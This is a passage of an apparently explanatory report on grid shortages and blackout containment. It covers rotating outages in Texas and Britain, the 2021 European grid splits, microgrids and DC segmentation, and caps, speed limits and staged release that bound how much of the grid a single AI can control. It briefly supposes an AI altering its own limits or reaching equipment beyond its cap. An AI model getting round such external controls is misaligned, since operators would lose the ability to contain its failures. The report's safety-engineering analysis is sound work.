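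CAISO expected much larger shortages a few days later, from 17 to 19 August, but the state had more warning and appealed to everyone to use less electricity. Peak demand was as much as 4,000 MW below the day-ahead forecasts, so nobody had to be cut off.

### Texas: outages that did not rotate

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies across Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by the US federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability organisation NERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days.

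Shortly after midnight on 15 February, the frequency began to fall. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, ordered a 1,000 MW cut in demand at 1:20 a.m. and then another cut, but power stations kept failing. If the frequency had stayed below a certain level for nine minutes, relays at many power stations would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes before further cuts raised it.

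By 7 p.m. ERCOT had cut 20,000 MW, and cuts continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died during the event. Most of the deaths were connected to the outages, and causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. The cuts prevented a total collapse, but they were much longer and less evenly shared than rotating outages are supposed to be.

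A simple ratio explains why rotation breaks down in a large shortage:

share of time without power = power to be cut / normal demand on the circuits that can take turns

If demand without the cuts had been 70,000 MW and every circuit in Texas had taken turns, a cut of 20,000 MW would have left each one without power 29% of the time, or about seven hours a day. But companies exempt circuits that supply hospitals and other critical sites, and reserve others for the relays that respond to frequency. If these circuits accounted for 45,000 MW, only 25,000 MW would be left to rotate, and each remaining circuit would be off 80% of the time, or 19 hours a day. If only 20,000 MW were left, none of the remaining circuits could be reconnected.

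FERC and NERC found that the size and length of the cuts made them difficult to rotate, and that operators had to switch off circuits meant for the automatic relays. This weakened the grid's last defence, because a relay cannot reduce demand if its circuit is already off.

Some of the cuts also reduced the supply of electricity. Gas wells and processing plants need power, and much of Texas's electricity comes from gas. According to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, a summary from an association of Minnesota utilities, ERCOT had not expected its outages to affect gas production and processing. If each megawatt of customers cut off also removes a fraction f of a megawatt of generation, the total cut has to be larger than the original shortage:

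total cut = original shortage / (1 − f)

With a shortage of 10,000 MW, operators would have to cut about 11,100 MW if f = 0.1 and 20,000 MW if f = 0.5. Nobody knows the true value of f for Texas, because companies had not identified many of the critical gas sites beforehand. Cutting power to gas sites was probably not the main cause of the shortage. Frozen equipment caused 44% of generator failures across the affected region and gas supply problems caused 27%, and many of those gas problems also began with frozen wells. NBC DFW, a Dallas television station, reported that a state committee later began mapping the parts of the gas system that power stations depend on most.

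### Britain's plan for sharing a shortage

Britain has a plan for a long shortage. The UK government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* divides each local network into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand. Together they cover 90% of demand, which leaves some room for sites outside the rota. Each customer's block letter depends on where they connect to the network, and the letter V marks protected sites. Western Power Distribution's *Rota Load Disconnection* describes 18 rota plans, which set how many blocks are off at once and in what order.

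Each block would be off for up to three hours at a time, according to Sainsbury's Energy's *Emergency power cuts*. At the mildest level, with one block off at a time, more than a million people would be without power, but each home would lose power for only three hours in every 54. To cut 30% of demand, roughly the share cut in Texas, companies would switch off six blocks at once, and each home would have three hours without power followed by six hours with it. Outages could be worse than this in cold weather, because homes draw more power than usual when their heating comes back on.

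The rota is fair in that everyone in it takes a similar turn, and households can find out their letter in advance. The government could publish an indicative plan up to a week ahead, which suits a fuel shortage or a long cold spell. If an AI error caused a shortage within minutes, the relays or an emergency instruction would take effect first, and companies could begin the rota only if the shortage lasted.

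### Protected sites and people at home

The sites that Britain protects include air traffic control centres and some major hospitals with emergency departments, according to National Grid's *Rota load disconnections*. Organisations have to apply for protection. Homes cannot qualify, even if someone who lives there depends on medical equipment. Suppliers and network companies keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, but customers on it can still be cut off.

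Part of the reason is that companies switch off whole circuits. A hospital can stay connected while its neighbours lose power only if it has its own circuit, which NESO calls a discrete feeder. A home usually shares its circuit with hundreds of others. Exempting every circuit that serves someone who uses a ventilator or an oxygen machine could leave too few circuits to rotate the outages among, as the Texas example shows.

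Network companies therefore expect these customers to rely on backup power. UK Power Networks' *Power Sharing* notes that these customers often have equipment that lasts several hours, and advises them to consult the supplier of their medical equipment. Such backup may be enough for a three-hour outage, but it would not have been enough in Texas.

Protected sites can also lose power when a shortage is severe. After the Texas city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. Elsewhere in the state, burst pipes and power cuts lowered water pressure so far that authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. A pumping station may deserve protection ahead of many sites that look more important, because so many people depend on it.

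### Measuring whether outages fall unevenly

A power company can treat people unequally without considering income or race. Suppose that 40% of homes in a wealthy central district share a circuit with a hospital or police station, compared with 10% in a poorer suburb. If the company exempts those circuits from planned outages and chooses at random among the rest, a home in the suburb is 1.5 times as likely to lose power, because 90% of homes there are eligible, compared with 60% in the central district.

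The available data can hide such a difference. The Californian figures are totals for each company, with no breakdown by neighbourhood. Satellite images taken at night can show which districts went dark, but clouds can block the view, and planned outages look the same as those caused by a fallen line. Household surveys can record who lives in a home and how cold it became, but they depend on memory and on who replies. Smart-meter records would be more precise where companies have installed the meters and agree to share the data.

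Two researchers could also reach opposite conclusions from the same records. One might compare districts with similar numbers of hospitals, find no difference by income, and conclude that the company did not discriminate. The other might compare districts without accounting for hospitals and find that poorer people lost power more often. Both could be right, because the first tested how the company chose which circuits to cut off and the second measured who lost power.

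Even if everyone lost power for the same number of hours, some people would be harmed more than others. A healthy person in a well-insulated house can manage an outage that endangers someone with a lung disease in a draughty one.

### What changes if an AI chooses

An AI could improve on a fixed rota in some respects. It could predict how much disconnecting each circuit would reduce demand on the grid at a particular hour, allowing for the local solar power that would also be lost, which the British relays did not do in 2019. This could leave fewer people cut off, but the result depends on what the AI's designers set it to minimise.

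If the AI minimises the number of customers without power, it will tend to cut off circuits with a few large users, which could include gas plants or waterworks unless someone has labelled them as critical. If it minimises economic losses, it may cut off poorer districts first, because estimates based on what people would pay for electricity give less weight to people with less money. In Texas, critical gas sites were missing from the lists of sites to keep powered, and an AI using the same lists could have cut them off too, and faster.

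The British government's 2026 vision of a largely self-running energy system raised the concern that areas with fewer smart meters or controllable devices might be treated worse. Suppose two districts each use 100 MW. In the first, an AI can turn down 30 MW of car chargers and heat pumps. The second has no such devices, so the AI can reduce its demand only by switching off whole circuits. In a shortage of 50 MW, an AI designed to disconnect as few people as possible will take 30 MW from the devices and the other 20 MW by blacking out a fifth of the second district. Each choice looks sensible on its own, but the AI will make the same one in every similar shortage, so the second district will lose power each time. Its residents might also be the ones who cannot afford electric cars.

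The opposite bias is also possible. If only homes with smart meters can be disconnected individually, an AI might cut those homes off first and keep everyone else connected.

Engineers can limit both problems with a rule set outside the AI, such as a weekly limit on each household's hours without power, or a requirement to cut off the circuits that have lost power for the fewest hours so far. Anyone with the outage records could check whether the AI had followed the rule. Such a rule sacrifices some efficiency and still needs exceptions for critical sites.

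There is little evidence about what the public would accept. Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024) describes three workshops with 36 people, too few to represent the country. Participants readily accepted AI on energy networks and did not expect to opt out of it, but they wanted people to oversee it at every stage. They were wary of letting AI classify customers as vulnerable and act on the result, because it might make mistakes. One participant, discussing AI that adjusts home appliances as prices change, worried about disabled people and people on benefits: "How do we know they won't just turn the system off."

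An AI that chose a new group every few minutes would also make outages harder to prepare for. Someone with a medical device can charge its battery before a three-hour outage only if the outage is announced beforehand. For planned outages, it may be better for an AI to propose a rota in advance and for people to approve and publish it.

### Finer control through smart meters

Many smart meters contain a switch that can disconnect a single home remotely. A utility could use these switches to keep power on for someone who uses a ventilator while cutting off the neighbours. It could also spare a small gas compressor on an otherwise ordinary circuit, if that site had a suitable meter.

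Some meters can limit a home's consumption without cutting it off. Suppose that 10,000 homes use an average of 2 kW each, or 20 MW in total, and a company has to save 6 MW. It could disconnect 3,000 homes, or limit all 10,000 so that the average falls to 1.4 kW. The limit on each home could be somewhat above 1.4 kW, because some homes would already be using less than that. Most people could keep their lights, fridge and internet connection, and many medical devices would keep working. A home with electric heating could still become dangerously cold if the limit lasted for days, as the shortage in Texas did.

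This method depends on an accurate list of who needs protection. People may not register, their circumstances change, and some will not want an energy company to hold their medical details. An AI could use patterns of electricity use to look for unregistered people, but it would miss some and wrongly include others. The participants in Ofgem's workshops were uneasy about this kind of classification.

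Meters are also a poor replacement for relays when frequency is falling, because a company would have to send instructions to thousands or millions of meters over a communications network that might be overloaded or without power. Meters suit slower shortages, when operators have time to plan.

The same switches would create a new way for AI to cause an outage. A faulty program with access to every meter could disconnect homes across the country while the grid had plenty of power. On existing circuits, PG&E's staff had to go to the switches and operate them by hand. This kept customers waiting, but it also meant that no single software error could have operated them all.

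## Dividing the network so that a blackout stops at a boundary

A rota shares out a shortage while the grid is still running. If the grid collapses, everyone connected to it loses power, so the worst possible blackout is as large as the connected network. Engineers can divide a network in three ways. With planned islanding, they disconnect chosen lines during an emergency. With a microgrid, they equip a small area, such as a village or a hospital site, to run alone. With direct-current segmentation, they permanently replace the alternating-current lines between regions with direct-current (DC) links. Each could contain a failure whatever its cause, including a faulty AI. The evidence comes from simulations and real failures that investigators did not attribute to AI.

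### Splitting a grid during an emergency

*Addressing intra-area oscillations and frequency stability after DC segmentation* (Robin, Renedo and colleagues, 2025) describes islanding as a temporary measure that splits a grid into stable areas until operators have dealt with the fault. Protection equipment must detect that a disturbance is spreading, then open every line across the boundary at almost the same moment, because any line left in service would have to carry the power from all the others. Each island corrects its own imbalance, and once the islands are steady, operators reconnect them.

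An island needs enough generation to meet its demand, or a way to disconnect the excess demand at once. It needs its own reserve, and enough inertia to give that reserve time to act. Its generators and reactors must control the voltage, which can jump when lines open. At least one switch on the boundary must be able to check that the two sides are in step before it closes, because joining grids that are out of step can damage generators.

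Suppose a grid has three districts in a row, and the southern one begins to collapse. The north has 900 MW of demand, a 150 MW battery, and hydroelectric stations producing 1,000 MW out of a possible 1,300 MW. The centre has 1,100 MW of demand but only 600 MW of wind and solar power, so it imports 100 MW from the north and 400 MW from the south. The hydroelectric generators store 4 GVA·s of energy and are the only source of inertia in the north and centre.

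| | Cut between centre and south | Cut between north and centre |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the island | 2,000 MW | 900 MW |
| Generation running | 1,600 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Imbalance | 400 MW short | 100 MW surplus |
| Initial change in frequency | Falls at 2.5 Hz per second | Rises at 0.63 Hz per second |
| Likely result | Collapse | Survival |

After the first cut, the frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz in half a second, before the battery could respond fully. After the second, the hydroelectric stations have to reduce their output by only 100 MW, and the battery can cover the sudden failure of a machine of up to 150 MW.

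But the second cut leaves the centre without power. If relays disconnected 400 MW of demand there just as the southern lines opened, the larger island would start in balance and could keep 1,600 MW of demand supplied instead of 900 MW. Engineers therefore have to plan which customers to disconnect as well as which lines to open.

A grid that splits without a plan is unlikely to divide into areas where supply matches demand. ENTSO-E warns that once frequency changes faster than a certain rate, the system splits at random and has little chance of surviving. *Less is More* (2019) proposes switching off some of the lines between areas in advance and adding a controller that helps to keep a failure local. In a simulation of a standard test grid with 118 connection points, this resisted cascades much better than conventional automatic control. However, the simulation used simplified equations that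 are less accurate for large disturbances, which matter most here.

### The European splits of 2021

Continental Europe's shared grid split into two parts twice in 2021. On 8 January, warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday reduced demand in the Balkans while western Europe was cold, so a lot of power flowed north-west. Some of it passed through a coupler that joined two busbars in a Croatian substation. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the Croatian operator's network model treated the two busbars as a single point, so automatic security checks could not include the coupler. An AI that relied on the same model would have missed the danger too.

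The coupler overloaded and disconnected at 14:04, followed by nearby equipment. Lines then disconnected one after another from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic within 20 seconds.

On 24 July 2021, a forest fire in southern France disconnected both circuits of a 400,000-volt line about two minutes apart. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021) records that RTE, the French operator, did not know about the fire. After the first circuit failed, RTE and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, agreed to cut exports to Spain from 2,500 MW to 1,200 MW, but the second circuit failed before the cut took effect.

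The power that an alternating-current connection can carry has a ceiling:

power = (V² / X) × sin δ

Here V is the voltage, X is the reactance of the connection, and δ is the angle by which one side's voltage wave leads the other's. Losing a line raises X, so the same power needs a larger angle. At 90 degrees the power reaches its maximum, and beyond that the two sides fall out of step. The angle between France and Spain came close to 90 degrees after the second failure. About 73 seconds later a third line overloaded and disconnected, and Iberia fell out of step. RTE and Red Eléctrica had planned for the grids to separate at this boundary if they fell out of step, and had installed protection to do this on every line between the two countries. The last line opened about four seconds later.

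| Date | Area | Change in supply when the grid split | Furthest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | North-west | 5,800 MW short | 49.74 Hz |
| 8 January | South-east | 5,800 MW surplus | 50.6 Hz |
| 24 July | Iberia | About 2,500 MW of imports lost | 48.68 Hz |
| 24 July | Rest of the grid | About 2,500 MW surplus | 50.06 Hz |

The smaller side had the larger disturbance both times. In January, the frequency changed at 0.3 Hz per second in the south-east and 0.06 Hz per second in the north-west. Since the imbalance was the same size on both sides, the formula for the rate of change implies that the north-west had about five times as much inertia, roughly 2,400 GVA·s compared with 480.

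DC links also brought the north-west up to 535 MW from the Nordic grid and 60 MW from Great Britain. France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial demand under contracts that allowed this. The two sides rejoined after about an hour, with no major loss of supply.

Iberia did worse in July. Its own fastest reserve was 430 MW, or 1.2% of its 35,400 MW of demand, because it normally shared reserve with the rest of Europe. Relays disconnected more than 2,300 MW of pumps and between 4,306 and 4,872 MW of other demand, depending on which of ENTSO-E's two figures for Portugal is correct. The disconnected demand was much larger than the lost imports because about 3,764 MW of generation also disconnected.

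High voltage was the largest known reason for the generator losses in Spain. Operators had switched off shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage near the border was low, and after the split the voltage there rose to 451,200 volts. The Iberian grid survived that split, whereas in April 2025 the border lines opened when Spain's grid was already collapsing.

Rejoining the two areas also disturbed the grid. When operators closed the first line at 17:09, their frequencies still differed by 0.218 Hz. Power swung back and forth for about 30 seconds, with a difference of 1,840 MW between the highest and lowest flows.

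Future splits could be worse because the grid will have less inertia and carry more power between regions. *Project Inertia Phase 2* (ENTSO-E, 2023) tests many possible ways the continent's grid could split in two. ENTSO-E (2025) is most concerned about splits in which frequency changes faster than 1 Hz per second on both sides, because both halves might black out, leaving neither able to help restart the other.

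### Microgrids

A microgrid is a small network with its own generation or storage and a switch where it joins the main grid. When the main supply fails, the switch opens. A battery or generator then sets the local frequency and voltage, which most solar equipment normally copies from the main grid. A controller disconnects less important demand if supply is short. When the main grid returns, the controller matches the local frequency and voltage to the grid's and closes the switch.

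A microgrid can keep its generators running during a blackout because a switch disconnects them from the lines outside, which stay dead. An ordinary district with many solar panels can't do this, because loss-of-mains protection, which contributed to the British power cut of 2019, would shut its generators down.

How long a section of the network can run alone depends on its stored energy. A village that uses 2 MW could run from a 10 MWh battery for five hours. If the battery supplied only a clinic, a water pump and a phone mast, which together use 0.5 MW, it would last 20 hours, or longer if solar panels recharged it. That could protect people through a short outage, but a winter emergency like the one in Texas would require a generator with several days of fuel.

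Some small islands formed by accident during the July 2021 split. Frequency relays in Portugal disconnected both the generation and the consumption of industrial sites that produce heat and electricity. ENTSO-E records 199 MW of generation and 172 MW of demand in these islands.

| Frequency at which the sites disconnected | Generation | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | 57 MW | 40 MW |
| 49.5 Hz | 81 MW | 58 MW |
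| 48.7 Hz | 61 MW | 73 MW |

These figures measure how well the islands matched supply and demand at the start, but not how many kept running. The last group was 12 MW short, so some sites would have needed to reduce demand or raise output immediately. The first two groups had a combined surplus of 40 MW, which the main grid lost just as it ran short. A microgrid that disconnects early while exporting power can protect its own customers but worsen the shortage for everyone else, so engineers need to coordinate the timing.

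### Segments joined by direct current

The flow of power on an alternating-current line changes automatically when there is a disturbance at either end. If one region loses a power station, its remaining generators slow down, the difference in voltage angle between the two ends of the line changes, and more power flows into the region. This helps replace the lost supply, but it can also overload the line and spread the failure.

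In a DC link between two regions, a converter at one end turns alternating current into direct current, and a converter at the other end turns it back. The converters' control systems set how much power flows, so the two regions can run at different frequencies. Robin and colleagues describe DC links that carry constant power as electrical firewalls.

The first documented case of dividing a grid this way was in southern China. Five direct-current links carried power from Yunnan to Guangdong alongside alternating-current lines. If a direct-current link failed, its power could move to the alternating-current lines and overload them. Operators judged this risk greater than the benefit of keeping those lines connected, and disconnected them in July 2016.

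A constant flow also blocks help. In 2025 the DC link between Spain and France kept exporting from Spain while the Spanish grid was collapsing. Robin and colleagues studied a controller that changes the flow according to the frequencies at the two ends:

extra power sent = K × (sender's frequency − receiver's frequency)

K sets how much power the link sends for each hertz of difference between the two regions' frequencies, and the controller also has a maximum. Suppose K is 1,000 MW per hertz and the maximum is 300 MW. If the receiving region falls to 49.2 Hz while the sender is at 50 Hz, the formula gives 800 MW, but the link sends only 300 MW. The sender can hold enough reserve to cover that. The maximum therefore limits the consequences for the sender while still allowing neighbours to help each other.

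Each segment has less inertia than the whole grid. If engineers split a grid into two equal segments, a sudden loss of supply in one makes its frequency fall twice as fast as the same loss would have on the whole grid. The controller can offset part of this fall, but only if it responds fast enough and the neighbouring segment has spare power.

Simulations suggest that the benefits could still be large. In *Analysis of the blackout risk reduction when segmenting large power systems* (2023), Gomila, Carreras and colleagues found that segmenting cut blackout risk by up to 60% in some cases. They then modelled continental Europe in *Reducing blackout risk by segmenting European power grid with HVDC lines* (2025). Dividing the grid at the Pyrenees cut total risk by about 30%, and dividing it into eastern and western halves cut the risk slightly more. The Pyrenees option looked better value because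 engineers would need to convert far fewer lines.

In both studies, the controls adjusted the DC flows during each cascade to cut off as little demand as possible. A real controller would have to do this with incomplete data and little time, so the figures may be optimistic.

The European study also used a type of model that cannot represent generators falling out of step, as Benedek and Ódor point out in *The effect of HVDC lines in power-grids via Kuramoto modelling* (2025). Their model, which covers 13,478 points on the European grid, does represent this. In it, they replaced 36 Baltic Sea cables, 0.2% of the connections, with DC links. Cascades became smaller in some conditions, but in others frequencies varied more between places. The researchers lacked real data on supply and demand at each point and chose the values at random, so the model is better at revealing possible side effects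 than at estimating their size. It also leaves out changes in voltage, which began the Iberian blackout.

### Can a grid be too large?

Carreras, Newman and Dobson studied this question in *Does size matter?* (2014) by simulating artificial grids of 100 to 1,600 nodes (connection points). Demand grew from day to day, and operators strengthened lines that had been involved in a blackout. Lines failed at random, the model rearranged generation to compensate, and any overloaded line then had a set probability of failing too. This repeated until no more lines failed. An earlier version of the model had approximately reproduced the pattern of blackout sizes in western North America.

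The researchers compared each large grid with a set of separate 100-node grids of the same total size. The separate grids had more blackouts, because each had fewer power stations and routes to choose from when demand fluctuated. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both cases. But very large blackouts were extremely rare in the separate grids, while the 1,600-node grid had a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a blackout falls only slowly as the size of the blackout increases.

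An invented distribution makes the difference clearer. Suppose that every blackout affects at least 10,000 customers, that the whole grid has 10 million, and that:

chance of affecting more than x customers = 10,000 / x

Under this heavy-tailed distribution, the average blackout affects about 79,000 customers, and one in 100 affects more than 1 million. If the probability instead fell exponentially with size, with the same average, only about one in 300,000 would affect more than 1 million.

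Suppose boundaries stop every blackout at 1 million customers. With the heavy tail, the average blackout shrinks by 29%, to about 56,000 customers. If the cost of a blackout grows with the square of its size, the average cost falls by 90%, because rare giant blackouts accounted for most of the cost. With the exponential distribution, the same cap would barely reduce either average.

Carreras and colleagues also assumed that a blackout's cost grows with the square of its size, because they multiplied the power lost by the duration and assumed that larger blackouts last proportionally longer. On this basis, the best size for a grid was 230 nodes when 7.5% of overloads caused a line to fail, and 1,895 nodes when only 0.9% did. More reliable equipment therefore justifies a larger grid. These node counts don't translate directly into a number of customers or square kilometres.

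The result depends on the assumption about how cost rises with blackout size. The large grid lost less power overall because it had fewer blackouts and the average blackout cut off the same share of demand. If a blackout twice as large were only twice as costly, the large grid would be better.

The costs of a blackout probably rise faster than its size. Newman argues in AIP Publishing's *Right-Sizing the Grid Could Reduce Blackout Risk* (2014) that power companies can repair small blackouts more easily because neighbouring regions can send help. After a continental blackout, there may be no neighbour with power to share. But duration may not rise in exact proportion to size, and a household without power for six hours is no better off when the next city still has power.

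### What division costs and when it is worthwhile

Countries need less reserve capacity when their grids are connected. If the largest power station in each of three countries produces 1,000 MW, the countries need 3,000 MW of reserve in total when they run separately. On a shared grid, 1,000 MW is enough if only one station fails at a time and the lines can carry the power where it is needed. Interconnection also lets a country with a surplus sell cheap power to one with a shortage, as the Balkans did on the day of the January 2021 split.

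Poland has relied on neighbouring grids in emergencies. In May 2021 a human error at a substation disconnected about 3,500 MW of generation. According to *New lines of defence*, an analysis by the energy research group Ember, flows from neighbouring countries rose at once to 4,500 MW and frequency fell by only 0.158 Hz. But those flows were 2,300 MW above the permitted level, and five lines were overloaded until Polish and German operators relieved them. The connection may have prevented a blackout, but one could also have spread through it. A DC link with a fixed maximum flow might have protected the neighbours' lines but delivered less help.

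A simple condition shows when division is worth considering. Suppose engineers divide a grid into m equal segments that fail independently, and the cost of a blackout grows with its size raised to the power b. Division reduces the total cost of blackouts if:

failure rate of each segment < failure rate of the whole grid × mᵇ⁻¹

If a blackout's cost is proportional to its size, b is 1, and dividing the grid reduces the total cost only if each segment fails less often than the undivided grid did. If b is 2, cost rises with the square of size, and each of four segments can fail up to four times as often without raising the total cost. For example, a grid that collapsed once in 40 years could become four segments that each collapse once in ten years, at the same total cost. The country would have 16 times as many blackouts, each a quarter of the size, and every household would lose power four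 times as often.

The condition leaves out the price of converters, the extra reserve and the lost trade, so the real threshold is stricter. Division is most likely to be worthwhile where only a few lines cross the boundary, both sides have enough generation and reserve, and a blackout of the whole grid would take much longer to repair. It makes little sense for a small region that depends on imports, unless DC links can replace most of the power and support it would lose. Carreras and colleagues simulated separate grids with no links, so the higher failure rate they found probably overstates how much more often a grid divided with DC links would fail. They suggest that weakly connected regions might combine the advantages of large and small grids.

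### When one AI controls both sides

The condition also assumes that segments fail independently. If one AI schedules power stations in all four segments and overestimates solar output everywhere, all four will be short of power on the same afternoon. The boundaries will not prevent a national blackout, because the shortage will start in every segment rather than spread from one to another. Each segment will also have less inertia and fewer neighbours to draw power from than the undivided grid would have had.

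Conventional software already has a related weakness. European operators use a shared platform that cancels out opposite imbalances. If one country is 300 MW short and another has 300 MW too much, neither needs to use its reserve. But if the grid has split between them, the surplus cannot reach the shortage. The panel that investigated the January split warned that the platform could in theory still cancel such imbalances, leaving both uncorrected. No harm resulted that day because almost all the participating countries were on the same side, but the panel recommended, in findings published by ENTSO-E, that operators develop procedures for such cases. An AI that balanced the whole continent would need information about a split within seconds to avoid the same mistake.

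DC links would also let a faulty AI do more harm. If it reversed a link from 1,000 MW in one direction to 1,000 MW in the other, one segment would lose 2,000 MW and the other would gain the same amount. A converter that limited the size and speed of such changes would help, provided the AI could not alter the limits.

Local protection at the boundary can act without the AI, as the relays between France and Spain did in 2021. But an AI that minimises cost may schedule large imports across the boundary, and the importing side will lose all of them when the lines disconnect. Engineers could cap those imports at what the importing side's own reserve can replace. They could also divide the AI's authority along the same boundaries as the network.

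## Limiting how much one AI system can control

Engineers can divide an AI's authority while keeping the grid's regions connected. The regions can still share power and reserve, but no single AI controls enough equipment to cause a shortage that the reserve can't cover. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) use the term "bounded deployment" for systems whose designers restrict the AI's authority, its connections and how far the effects of a failure can reach. Batteries are a good example because engineers know how much power each one can supply or absorb.

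### A cap in megawatts

Suppose one AI controls 6,000 MW of batteries on the British grid, and a fault switches them all from full discharge to full charge. Supply falls by 6,000 MW and demand rises by 6,000 MW, so the grid is 12,000 MW short. With 102 GVA·s of inertia, the frequency would start to fall at 2.9 Hz per second and reach 48.8 Hz in about 0.4 seconds, before the fastest reserve could respond. Disconnecting customers might not save the grid either. If every relay stage gave as little relief as the first did in 2019, together they would remove about 23% of demand, or 6,900 MW if demand was 30,000 MW.

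A cap prevents this by splitting the batteries into groups, each with its own controller, so that reversing one whole group causes no more than the largest secured loss:

2 × rated power of one group ≤ largest secured loss

If the largest secured loss is 1,800 MW, each group can hold at most 900 MW. Dividing 6,000 by 900 gives 6.7, so the operator needs seven groups of about 857 MW. The worst failure of one group then leaves the grid 1,714 MW short, which the reserve can cover. The limit is still 900 MW per group even if some of the batteries provide that reserve, because a battery that holds back 100 MW for reserve has 100 MW less output to lose when it fails.

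NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) calls 1,800 MW a "future largest loss" and uses it to calculate the new minimum inertia. Watt-Logic describes an error of 5.7 GW as more than four times the loss that NESO has to cover, which implies that the current figure is below about 1,430 MW. If the largest loss were 1,400 MW, the flow on Viking Link when it failed, each group could hold only 700 MW and the operator would need nine groups. The cap would have to change with the largest loss. Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 1 April 2027 for the next frequency risk report.

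Batteries can also fail in the opposite direction, switching from charging at full power to discharging at full power and creating a surplus. If the operator held only 1,000 MW of reserve against a surplus, each group could contain at most 500 MW of batteries, and the same fleet would need twelve groups.

Without a cap on how much one AI system can control, the operator could not count on having enough reserve for an AI failure. British rules list the failures that NESO must be able to withstand, which a document published by Ofgem (2026) calls "secured events". NESO secures the loss of any single unit in the Balancing Mechanism, but recommended against securing all simultaneous losses because the market does not have enough fast reserve to cover them. An AI that switched dozens of separately registered batteries from discharging to charging would cause simultaneous losses.

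The cap must also be outside the AI's control. If one AI holds the passwords for all 6,000 MW and is told to use only 900 MW, a fault or an attacker could still reach the rest. Each group needs its own access keys, and its batteries should accept commands only from that group's controller. Swissgrid's Optimizer has a related restriction, since its job is to activate only tertiary reserve.

A cap on power does not limit how the AI uses stored energy. Suppose all seven controllers rely on the same price forecast and empty their batteries at 4 p.m., two hours before the evening peak. The operator could then lack up to 6,000 MW that it had expected to use, even though no group had exceeded its cap. Requiring each group to keep a minimum charge would reduce this risk.

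### Speed limits, regional controllers and staged release

Limiting how quickly batteries can change their power gives people and other equipment time to react. If each battery may change by at most 10% of its rated power per minute, the fleet can change by 600 MW per minute. A full reversal would take 20 minutes, and staff who stopped it within three minutes would face a shortage of at most 1,800 MW. If nobody notices the error, the shortage still reaches 12,000 MW. The limit would also prevent batteries from providing the fastest reserve, so engineers would have to exempt the batteries' automatic response to frequency. The Dutch grid operators withdrew a similar limit partly because of doubts about enforcement. Enforcement is easier if the battery's own equipment applies the limit to every command from the AI.

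Giving each region its own controller limits the spread of faults that begin in one region's data or computers. If the controller for Scotland loses its information about which lines are in service, the others can carry on. However, when a regional group fails, the effect is concentrated in one area. A change of 1,714 MW in one place could overload lines or push the voltage outside its limits, even if the national reserve could cover the shortage. The loss in Granada during the Iberian cascade was much smaller, at 355 MW.

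An operator could instead draw each group's batteries equally from seven regions, so that a failed group would change the balance in each region by only about 245 MW. But each group's controller would need data from the whole country, and would lose contact with some of its batteries if the grid split. Regional groups with a lower cap would avoid both problems but would require more controllers.

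Staged release limits how many regions an error in new software can affect. The operator gives a new version to one region, monitors it, and restores the old version if something goes wrong. This works well for faults that appear on the first day, but less well for faults that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose a grid has seven regions, the operator updates one every 30 days, and the new version fails on one day in 1,000. There is about a 3% chance that the fault appears before the second region receives the update, and about an 84% chance that it does not appear in the 180 days before all seven regions have the new version.

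The protection also weakens early in the release, because once two groups run the new version, the same fault could reverse both and leave the grid 3,429 MW short. The operator should therefore make the single-group stage the longest, ideally running it through a winter, and can then add the remaining groups faster.

### A fallback inside each battery

Each battery also needs a simple rule for what to do when commands stop. Switching off is dangerous for a large fleet. If a central computer failed while 6,000 MW of batteries were discharging, and they all stopped at once, the grid would lose more than three times the largest loss it is secured against. The data centres in Virginia caused a similar problem when their backup systems all responded in the same way to protect their own buildings.

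A better rule is for each battery to hold its last output for a short time and then reduce it gradually. If the same fleet reduced its output over 30 minutes, it would lose 200 MW per minute, which slower reserve could replace. Throughout, each battery should respond to the grid frequency it measures itself. This limits the effect of a failed computer or communications link, but if the last command was wrong, the battery will keep following it for a while.

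Local equipment can also check whether a command looks wrong. For example, it could ignore an instruction to charge when the frequency is below 49.8 Hz. This check and the speed limit of 10% per minute work much better together than separately. Alone, the check might act too late, because a sudden reversal of the whole fleet would take the frequency from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz in under half a second. With the limit, the shortage would grow by only 10 MW per second, so the batteries would have time to detect the falling frequency and stop.

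Local checks of this kind would not catch a harmful command that looks reasonable. For example, a battery that measures a normal grid frequency cannot detect that the AI is emptying it too early in the day.

### When all seven groups fail together

The 900 MW cap protects customers only if the groups fail one at a time. If each group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of all seven failing in the same year would be 0.001⁷, or 1 in 10²¹. The chance of all seven failing at the same moment would be even lower.

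Now suppose the groups use the same model, and that 5% of each group's failures are common-cause failures, which affect all seven at once:

chance that all seven fail together = 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year

That is a 1 in 20,000 chance each year. When it happens, the grid is 12,000 MW short, the same as if the operator had not divided the fleet. The result depends heavily on the share of failures that are common-cause.

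| Share of failures that are common-cause | Chance per year that one group fails alone | Chance per year that all seven fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 144 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 179 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 286 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | None | 1 in 1,000 |

If 5% of failures affect every group at once, dividing the fleet makes the 12,000 MW failure 20 times less likely than with a single AI that fails once in 1,000 years. Adding more groups would not lower the probability further, because even seventy small groups using the same model would have a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of all failing together.

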